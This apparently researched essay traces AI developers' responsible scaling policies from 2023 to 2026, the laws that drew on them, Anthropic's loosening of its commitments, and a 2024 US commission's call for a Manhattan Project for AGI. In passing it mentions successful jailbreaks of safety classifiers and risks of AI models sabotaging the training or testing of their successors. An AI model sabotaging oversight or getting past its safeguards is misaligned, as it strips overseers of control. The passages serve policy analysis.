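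Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had spent months encouraging companies to adopt RSPs. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. If everyone had shared his views, he wrote, the world would have paused AI development immediately. But many people thought the danger was distant, small or manageable, and he hoped they might still agree to stop if specific warning signs appeared. That agreement would establish that a pause could be justified, and people could argue later about adding conditions. He also expected good regulation to be very hard to design, so he wanted someone to make a first attempt and learn from its faults.

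Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, addressed campaigners for a pause in *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, and should try to get that condition written into RSPs. Companies could act on a specific condition, while a general call to pause left it unclear what they should do. He added that companies would find it easier to commit early, because the strictest rules would apply only to future models and people give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. This helps explain why the policies spread quickly, but it also makes adopting one weak evidence that a company will comply once compliance becomes expensive.

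The most detailed criticism came from Simeon Campos, who was working on AI standards in European and international bodies. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, Campos (2023) compared RSPs with ISO 31000, a general international standard for managing risk. In ordinary risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable, then looks systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each possibility is, and reduces the total risk to that level. American rules for nuclear reactors, for instance, require designs in which the core would be damaged less than once in 10,000 years.

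Anthropic's policy started with particular capabilities instead and did not specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe. It described some dangers as "unlikely", and Campos pointed out that a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe has very different implications from a one-in-a-thousand chance. Without a number, nobody could later tell whether a company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky. He also complained that the policy had no systematic way to find unforeseen dangers. He most strongly criticized what he called the "white knight clause", METR's suggestion that a company might continue scaling if it believed its less careful rivals were more dangerous.

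Campos was right that the policy lacked a stated level of acceptable risk, and IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, an analysis from an AI policy institute, also recommended risk thresholds that outsiders could verify. It is less clear that numbers would have been meaningful in 2023. Forecasters and researchers whom Campos consulted put the yearly chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system at several per cent, up to 5 per cent, but this was an informal poll about systems that did not exist. Campos answered this kind of doubt by pointing to nuclear power, where engineers began estimating the probability of accidents in the 1970s, long before they understood them well, and improved with practice. Even with a poor estimate, the company would at least have had to state how much risk it was willing to accept.

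Another complaint was that the hardest part of the policy was still missing. A participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue published that month, called Anthropic's document "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions". Other critics feared that governments, which had only just become interested in AI risk, would settle for something weak.

### What each side predicted

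METR thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, companies would improve them through use, and regulators would probably set stricter requirements than the companies had. Christiano expected RSPs to make effective regulation more likely, and wrote that he would have had significant reservations about them otherwise. He also thought Anthropic's ASL-3 tests had a well over 90 per cent chance of giving a warning before an irreversible catastrophe.

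Hubinger went further and described a future in which governments turned the companies' policies into "hard regulation" while researchers learned to inspect a model's internal workings well enough to tell whether it was safe. Developers that couldn't pass such an inspection would have to stop scaling their most dangerous models. He presented this as one way things could go well, without saying it was the most likely outcome.

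Campos predicted that companies would not adopt ambitious policies unless governments forced them to. He expected companies to push for a weak version by arguing that pausing was unrealistic, and policymakers to have trouble telling it from a strong one. He also asked for an example of any industry that had raised such standards substantially within five years without a disaster. A defender of RSPs replied in the comments that AI's growing economic importance would keep giving governments opportunities to strengthen the rules.

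### From one company to an industry promise

METR had hoped for rapid adoption, and the number of policies did grow quickly. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both frameworks tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities.

Governments encouraged the trend. In the autumn of 2023, the British government issued guidance on "responsible capability scaling", which IAPS used to judge Anthropic's policy. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below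 those thresholds. Within eight months, the central promise of Anthropic's policy had become an international pledge, though it was voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking it.

By 2026, GovAI counted eleven companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks, so at least four of the sixteen original signatories had none. The count also shows little about how strong the frameworks are. Early in 2025, a reviewer of Hubinger's essay thought his plan looked worse than it had in 2023. The reviewer saw no likely way to get reasonable policies from 80 per cent of companies in time, and noted that even Anthropic had not yet set out its ASL-4 requirements.

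### What the laws took and what they left out

California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025. The law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that the major developers had already made publishing these frameworks "an industry best practice" but that not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient. The law therefore requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect model weights, use outside assessors and manage the risks of models they use internally.

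The law defines catastrophic risk more broadly than Anthropic's first policy did, starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But it leaves the main decisions to the company:

| Part of an RSP | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | A definition of ASL-3 | The company chooses and describes its own |
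| Protections | Listed for ASL-2 and ASL-3 | The company chooses and describes its own |
| Evaluation | After every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | No fixed schedule; a public summary of results with each new model |
| Response | Pause training or delay release if safeguards are not ready | None prescribed |
| Accountability | The board approves changes; a named officer reports every quarter | A legal duty to comply; published reasons for any material change |

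The company has to review its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model, but the law doesn't require any particular action if they are inadequate. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but legislators removed that requirement. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of internal models confidential, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature.

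New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. It will require large developers to implement, publish and adhere to a framework, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final text reduced developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* found that California's wording had replaced much of the original.

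In the EU, a code of practice published in July 2025 spells out how providers can meet the AI Act's requirements for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office. They must publish a summary only where this helps to manage the risks. The code is closer to the original idea than the American laws are, because signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. But each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which was Campos's main objection to RSPs.

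Christiano's expectation that RSPs would help regulation has some support, since California's legislators cited the companies' practice as a reason for making it compulsory. They might have passed a similar law anyway, or a stronger one. Neither California nor New York has enacted Hubinger's "hard regulation". Campos's prediction fits New York's history fairly well, though industry pressure can weaken a bill whether or not companies have published voluntary policies. METR expected outsiders to ask for higher standards than the companies had set themselves, but SB 53 requires less of developers than Anthropic promised two years earlier.

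The laws add a penalty for a company that breaks its published framework. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. A company may still rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days, and it can keep its legal promises separate from its voluntary ones. For example, GovAI notes that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties, alongside the RSP.

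## Responsible scaling policies: how and why they were loosened

By the spring of 2025, the three companies with the best-known policies had all reserved the right to do less about safety if their rivals did less. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind had made a similar change in February, when it updated its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

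Anthropic widened an escape clause in its responsible scaling policy in October 2024 and narrowed a security standard in May 2025. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy, dropping the implied promise to pause.

### The escape clause

Such a clause goes back to METR's proposal of September 2023. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones continued. It suggested that a company could keep scaling if it thought its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, including lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Holden Karnofsky reprints the passage in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had helped METR develop the design, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and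 led the work on version 3.0.

GovAI points out that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a much narrower exception. It let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was "a clearly bad actor" whose recklessness would probably cause a global catastrophe unless someone stopped it, in a case where AI could help with the defence. The October 2024 version required only that another developer would pass, or be "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards.

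The later clause also had conditions, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The rival's actions had to pose a serious risk to the world, and the justification was that Anthropic would add little to that risk. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

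The 2023 wording describes something close to a war, while the 2024 wording could cover ordinary competition. Companies rarely have exactly equivalent safeguards, so Anthropic could expect to eventually face a rival with similar models and weaker protections. From October 2024, Anthropic's promise to pause therefore depended on what its competitors did, although few people seem to have read it that way.

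### A narrower security standard

On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so Anthropic did not have to be able to stop them from stealing a model's weights. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, which Greenblatt doubted in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*. The size of the change depends on how many people count as sophisticated insiders, which could be many, since an AI company employs a lot of skilled engineers.

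Karnofsky's later account suggests that people at Anthropic had never agreed on what the standard meant. Some believed that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others had in mind a lower bar, which Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably meets even without its limits on outgoing data. Those limits had been a large part of the security effort. The new footnote adopted the lower bar days before the company had to meet it. Anthropic may well have been right about what was feasible, but a standard puts little pressure on a company that can redefine it so late.

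### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares it with version 2.2, drawing mostly on GovAI's analysis.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | A commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied a pause | No such commitment |
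| Who should act | Anthropic, subject to the escape clause | Anthropic for a modest list of safeguards, the whole industry for a more ambitious one |
| Later safety levels | Safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities, though ASL-4 was never clearly defined | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Security against state attackers | Required at higher capability thresholds | Recommended for the industry |
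| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| Assessment of overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future safeguards | Broad standards for later levels | A public Roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The changes concern what it will do about more capable models.

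Both versions make the stronger safeguards depend on competitors, but their defaults differ. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could relax them if rivals had weaker ones. Under the new one, it begins with less demanding safeguards and will strengthen them if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is often the case. Karnofsky himself notes that Anthropic has difficulty learning about competitors' safeguards or the models they use internally. Without that information, the new policy points towards carrying on where the old one would have pointed towards caution.

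The security change is the clearest example. Security Level 4 (SL4) on RAND's scale for protecting model weights is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic's old policy included an equivalent standard. Version 3.0 mentions SL4 only as a likely requirement for the whole industry, once models can help create new kinds of biological weapons or automate AI research.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model would have crossed the lower threshold for AI research if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic would then have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident and that its assessments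 were more subjective than it would have liked. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for more capable models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the duty to write an affirmative case. Some of the same analysis may still appear in the Risk Reports, and the new policy adds a risk category for AI systems that could sabotage the training or testing of their successors.

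Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks and dropped references to cyber operations. Anthropic gave no explanation. GovAI suggests that the company may have come to think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe as Anthropic defines it.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

A Risk Report covers every model Anthropic has released and any internal models it thinks pose significant additional risks. These include, at a minimum, any internal model deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each report must describe the dangers, the safeguards and the overall risk, and explain why the company decided to continue. If part of the reason is that rivals already pose similar risks, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to make Anthropic less dependent on profit. GovAI found no other leading AI company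 that explains such decisions in a structured way.

The reports still depend heavily on Anthropic's own judgement. Outside review is compulsory only when a model meets the very high bar of "highly capable" and the company has removed a significant amount from the public version of the report. Karnofsky explains that outside review gives a third party great influence over the company's reputation. He also says that suitable reviewers without conflicts of interest are hard to find, especially since many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and might donate to them. Anthropic was already testing such reviews voluntarily. GovAI accepted that few suitable organisations existed but thought Anthropic could do more to help create them, for example by committing to work with them.

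The Roadmap replaces safeguards that Anthropic would have needed with goals that it thinks it can reach. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Another is to keep central records of all important AI development work and have AI search them for signs of misconduct by staff or models. The goals are public, but Anthropic does not promise to stop if it misses them.

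Supporters and critics disagree about whether such goals will motivate the company. Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked mostly because everyone at Anthropic knew the leadership had publicly endorsed a goal, so missing it would be embarrassing and would show up in performance reviews. He writes that a runner gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. Mowshowitz doubts that embarrassment will be enough, because the possibility of having to stop made the earlier safeguards urgent. Karnofsky concedes that the question is open.

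### The revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate. Anthropic also announced that it had met two Roadmap goals: launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. It sensibly replaced the first goal with more detailed ones, since launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it. Version 3.2 modestly tightened the policy by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

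Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The February threshold covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19. But the model must also be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes could design and use a weapon without recruiting one. The lower damage level makes the threshold easier to reach and the specialist requirement probably makes it harder, so it isn't obvious whether Anthropic loosened the rule.

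The AI research threshold also became more precise. A model now meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress is running, or seems about to run, at double its normal pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows threefold and better algorithms make it three times as effective:

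normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold growth in effective compute

year at double the pace: 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth

Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, a far higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. The pace must be compared with both the expected rate of progress and the fastest rate over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. A company can measure this better than it can judge whether a model resembles an entry-level researcher. But it may recognise the acceleration only once it is under way, whereas the old threshold was meant to give earlier warning.

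### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

The 2023 design assumed that tests would show when a model had become dangerous. Anthropic found that its models could enter a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

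Anthropic could still apply safeguards as a precaution, and it did, but it could not persuade anyone else. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence it could use to urge other companies and governments to act, but "we cannot rule it out" is weak evidence. Karnofsky came to think it had been a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to avoid imposing serious risk but late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed. He expected that if Anthropic paused somewhere in between, most people would think it was raising a false alarm.

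Anthropic also argued that one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It cited RAND's view that Security Level 5 (SL5), which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is good evidence about SL5, but Anthropic moved SL4 into its industry recommendations, and the argument about SL4 depends more on the lack of time. Karnofsky reports that the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching security ready by then except pausing development, potentially for years, or severely restricting how Anthropic used its models.

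Regulation might have solved the problem by slowing everyone down together, but the US federal government showed little interest. Anthropic described a political climate that had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. GovAI accepted this but thought Anthropic's own reasoning implied that it should have campaigned harder for strong rules. A participant in the discussion of Mowshowitz's essay went further, arguing that Anthropic could hardly complain about the lack of consensus because it had done little to create one, for instance by making a public sacrifice as its thresholds came into play. This is a fair objection to treating the political climate as outside the company's influence, but it doesn't show that a stronger campaign would have worked.

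The remaining reason was the incentives the old policy created. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, at great cost and, in Karnofsky's view, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were not capable enough or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he disliked the position it was in. The old policy relied on honest test results but gave the people interpreting them a strong reason to prefer one answer. Version 3.0 removes much of that pressure by dropping the requirement to pause or slow down, which makes it easier for Anthropic both to admit that a model is dangerous and to release it.

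Anthropic and Karnofsky emphasized different reasons for the change. The company's announcement cited the ambiguity of the tests, the political climate and the difficulty of the later safeguards. Karnofsky, who had been pushing for the change since February 2025, wrote that its main purpose was to correct design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by 2026. He acknowledged that companies had adopted these policies when those prospects were near their peak, with a summit and a US executive order on the way. The prospects had therefore worsened since 2023, but mostly a year or more before Anthropic changed its policy. In May 2025 the company was still calling the policy a public commitment, although Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, said staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January.

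### What the old policy achieved

Anthropic credits the policy with making it build stronger safeguards. The best-documented example is its defence against jailbreaks. Karnofsky is confident that Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like an RSP. Researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because the policy created a need for them. A lot of duller work followed. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into production systems and keep running costs low, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and Anthropic had to make sure that partners offering its models ran the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, and the published policy gave them a reason to cooperate.

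Anthropic justified its ASL-3 safeguards in a written report. When someone proposed weakening a protection, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update. Anthropic also found that it could run the ASL-3 protections at a reasonable cost.

Karnofsky thinks the policy helped the company build up its security staff and tools, but he worries that focusing on preventing theft of the model weights drew effort away from many small, unexciting improvements. Even for jailbreaks, he is unsure whether the result justified the work.

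The strength of the defences is also disputed. In the LessWrong discussion under Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs that online forum and has long criticised Anthropic, guessed that anyone could jailbreak any model with roughly ten hours of effort, which would hardly delay a serious attacker. His example involved the nerve agent sarin, and another participant replied that Anthropic had explicitly left such chemical weapons out of the protections it announced in May 2025. A member of the team behind the example confirmed this, but added that the team had later broken the biological filters too, in about 40 hours of work, and that the weakness was patched after they reported it. By contrast, the British government's AI Security Institute had needed many months to find one universal jailbreak. The defences therefore make a model considerably harder to attack than an unprotected one,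 but a skilled team can still get through.

This is decent evidence that a policy can make a company do difficult safety work. Nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, though, and nobody can observe what the company would have done without the policy. The evidence also concerns a goal that turned out to be achievable. The policy's main promise covered what would happen when a goal could not be met, and Anthropic withdrew that promise before testing it.

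### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Some had said that the company was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't achieve it. He also quoted a public exchange from 2023 in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher who had helped draft the policy, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it.

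Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had only been describing what the policy contained and had never claimed that Anthropic would not change it. He added that his case for RSPs had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely. Habryka disagreed, arguing that a website that assures users it will never share their private messages cannot later change its privacy policy, share them, and say that it was only describing the old text.

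Thomas thought this exchange was a poor example but largely accepted the broader complaint. He agreed that the policy's first version and many employees' statements had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, and he included himself among those who had shown poor judgement. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked whether staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas granted that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He disagreed about regulation, because he saw the voluntary commitments as a trial that might have made similar laws more likely.

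Karnofsky responded that he had always seen the original policy as a first version. He said that it had an escape clause, that Anthropic could always revise it, and that a voluntary pause by one company had never been one of his main goals. The record mostly supports his claim that he had been consistent. In an earlier paper on if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability, he wrote that companies would delay development if needed, but he also recommended escape clauses. Even Habryka agreed that Karnofsky had been clear all along.

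But Karnofsky was not at Anthropic in 2023, and his understanding fits METR's proposal better than the policy Anthropic adopted. METR's model clause allowed a company to continue because its competitors were dangerous, while Anthropic's first clause was for extreme emergencies. Anyone who concluded from that policy in 2023 that Anthropic would pause even if its rivals didn't had read it correctly, except that the company could amend it. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the power to amend the policy includes the power to remove its central promise. Legally it surely does, but it's much less clear that people who supported or joined the company because of that promise should have expected its removal.

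Few critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy. Habryka called it unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He would have liked Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but not because of a promise he thought it should never have made. Mowshowitz likewise preferred an open withdrawal to a quiet violation later. Both insisted that a company should lose some trust when it breaks a promise, even for good reasons, because promises would otherwise be worthless. Mowshowitz therefore wants Anthropic to describe its new commitments as intentions. Karnofsky would prefer people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening. This would make policies easier to fix but less useful to anyone who has to rely on them.

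Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and said that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping its model training. Chris Painter of METR took the change as more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He welcomed the new reports but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without setting off an alarm.

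Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the change at first, mainly because dropping the pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable after studying the policy. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly and publish more about the risks. They preferred the third option. Using the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They changed their minds partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. They also warned that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

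### What the critics had predicted

Anthropic now says it made the change because a careful developer might fall behind careless ones. METR's clause addressed this problem in 2023, and METR also wrote at the time that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

Habryka doubted the policy within weeks of its publication. In the October 2023 dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, he worried that Anthropic would win the support of AI safety researchers by promising to define its hardest requirements later, then never do so. He and the other participant, Ryan Greenblatt, put the chance of that at roughly 40 per cent over two years, provided no model had reached ASL-3 by then. Anthropic applied ASL-3 within the two years, so the forecast does not strictly apply, but the company never clearly defined ASL-4. Habryka also says he repeatedly told people that security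 against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it, as it later did.

In the 2026 discussion, a participant, apparently Greenblatt, told Habryka that his perspective on RSPs had "aged better than mine" and promised to write about why. Greenblatt had taken the more hopeful side in the 2023 dialogue. The participant still disagreed with significant parts of Habryka's current argument, which included the claim that the whole strategy of if-then commitments had been a huge waste of resources. Hubinger had also once thought there was a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market's probability had fallen to about zero.

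Other claims of foresight are harder to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, wrote in 2026 that he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's essay searched for a written prediction and could not find one. Habryka remembered Yudkowsky making several such predictions aloud at a conference in 2024, in front of more than 30 people.

In the same discussion, one participant asked whether anyone had predicted how the thresholds would fail, with Anthropic unable to rule out a danger long before it could show that the danger was real. He knew of no one who had, and the replies offered only one possible example, a conversation among Anthropic's own leaders. Critics had warned in general terms that the tests were immature, and METR had admitted it. The critics were also right that competition would weaken the commitments. But the long period of ambiguity,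 which did much to make pausing alone look pointless, seems to have surprised nearly everyone.

### Deciding whether to hold back a model

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has had no rule committing it to pause when it thinks the risks are unacceptable. GovAI finds it unclear whether the company would pause even if it could not meet the commitments that apply whatever its rivals do. Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company could be right in some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document. But he doubts that he can define them precisely enough for a commitment, because so much depends on the political climate and on who would find the evidence of danger convincing.

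If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, it has to explain why in a Risk Report. According to Karnofsky, the company must use the report to compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, as far as it knows them, and to describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The company could also withhold a finished model from the public but use it for its own research. That would cost much less than pausing development, but someone could still steal the model or misuse it internally. The 2023 policy covered this case by requiring security measures before training a model at a new level. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but a delayed release alone would probably not meet that test.

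## The 2024 recommendation of a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence

Before Anthropic cited competition between companies as one reason for loosening its policy, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) had urged the United States to compete as a country. Congress created this advisory body in 2000 to study how economic ties with China affect national security. According to USCC's *About Us*, the Senate majority and minority leaders, the House speaker and the House minority leader each appoint three of its twelve members to renewable two-year terms.

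The commission can hold hearings and brief lawmakers, but it can't fund a programme or order anyone to start one. Its 19 November 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI was therefore only advice, and Congress has not adopted it.

### What the commission recommended

USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins by recommending that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. Specifically, it recommends that Congress give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

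Federal agencies usually depend on Congress for new funding each year. Without a multiyear contract, a company that builds a large data centre for the government could lose its customer in the next budget.

The DX rating is the higher of two ratings in a system based on the Defense Production Act, which was also the legal basis for the reporting requirements in Executive Order 14110. Suppliers must fill rated orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before all others. The Pentagon normally reserves the rating for a few top-priority programmes, such as nuclear missiles. The commission's wording could cover most of an industry, from chips to cooling equipment. AI projects would then get electrical transformers, for example, before other buyers, but the rating would do little to settle which AI project gets scarce chips, because nearly all the competing orders could carry it.

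The recommendation doesn't specify a funding amount, a responsible agency or a deadline. It also doesn't specify who would own the finished system, or require anyone to test it, keep it under human control or protect it from theft. The lack of protection from theft is odd because the commission chose the Manhattan Project as its model. Soviet spies penetrated that project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test.

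### The evidence in the report

The recommendation comes from the report's third chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which also covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. On AI, the chapter finds that China was investing heavily but having "mixed success". The United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. The chapter cites one estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and another that China's state-led investment in semiconductors had totaled more than $150 billion since 2014.

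The chapter also has good evidence that China wanted to lead in AI, but none that its government had set itself the goal of building a machine that outperforms people at everything. In 2017, two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best Go player, the government published a plan to make the country a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. The chapter also cites earlier state projects, including Project 596, the crash programme that produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964. But a government can want a leading AI industry, with better factories and weapons, without trying to build such a machine.

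The definition of AGI is also unclear. Its first half describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but its second half says AGI "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that matched a competent professional in every field would meet the first condition and fail the second. Most people would call a system that met the second condition superintelligence, and it might arrive years later, or never. Congress would need to know which condition counts as success for a programme meant to reach AGI first. The commission's research paper *Two Loops* (2026) still referred readers to the 2024 definition.

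### Lovely's criticism and a reply

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about AI, published a detailed criticism on the day the report came out. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", and Reuters had printed the claim without challenging it. Lovely searched the report for evidence and found only a handful of mentions of AGI in nearly 800 pages, all in passages that recommend the American programme. Lovely expected far more people to read the news story than the report.

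Lovely then looked at the 2017 plan, which set a target of one trillion yuan for China's AI industry in 2030, or about $190 billion by Lovely's conversion. A 2024 commercial forecast put the Chinese market at $155 billion in 2030 and the American one at $224 billion. A government that expected AGI by 2030 would presumably have expected much more growth. Lovely argued that the commission hadn't shown that China was racing, but did not claim to know that it wasn't. Lovely compared the claim of a race to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians greatly exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles.

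The report also contained elementary mistakes. It referred to "ChatGPT-3", which has never existed (ChatGPT first ran on GPT-3.5), and described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". Lovely thought this showed that nobody who knew much about AI had read the draft.

One reader objected that such mistakes had no bearing on the central point, since a person can muddle product names and still be right that AGI would matter enormously and might come soon. The reader also thought a public 2017 plan was a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately intended in 2024, after nearly everyone had changed their minds about AI. Lovely answered that these were basic factual errors that should affect how seriously people took the report, and that the commission's failure to find evidence that China was racing to build AGI was itself fairly good evidence that it wasn't.

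The reader seems right about the plan, and right that the errors don't refute the argument. But the errors do affect how much to trust the commission, which matters more than usual here because the report supports its first recommendation with little besides the commission's judgement. Lovely's last argument is weaker than it looks. A lack of evidence that China was pursuing AGI counts against the claim only if someone looked for that evidence, and the chapter surveys chips, cloud computing, models and data without examining whether China was pursuing AGI.

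### The commissioners' case

Michael Kuiken, a former Senate aide, argued for the recommendation when the commission released the report. The Washington Times (2024) quoted him as saying that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China's government reached AGI first. He and Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, made the argument more fully to Axios in February 2025.

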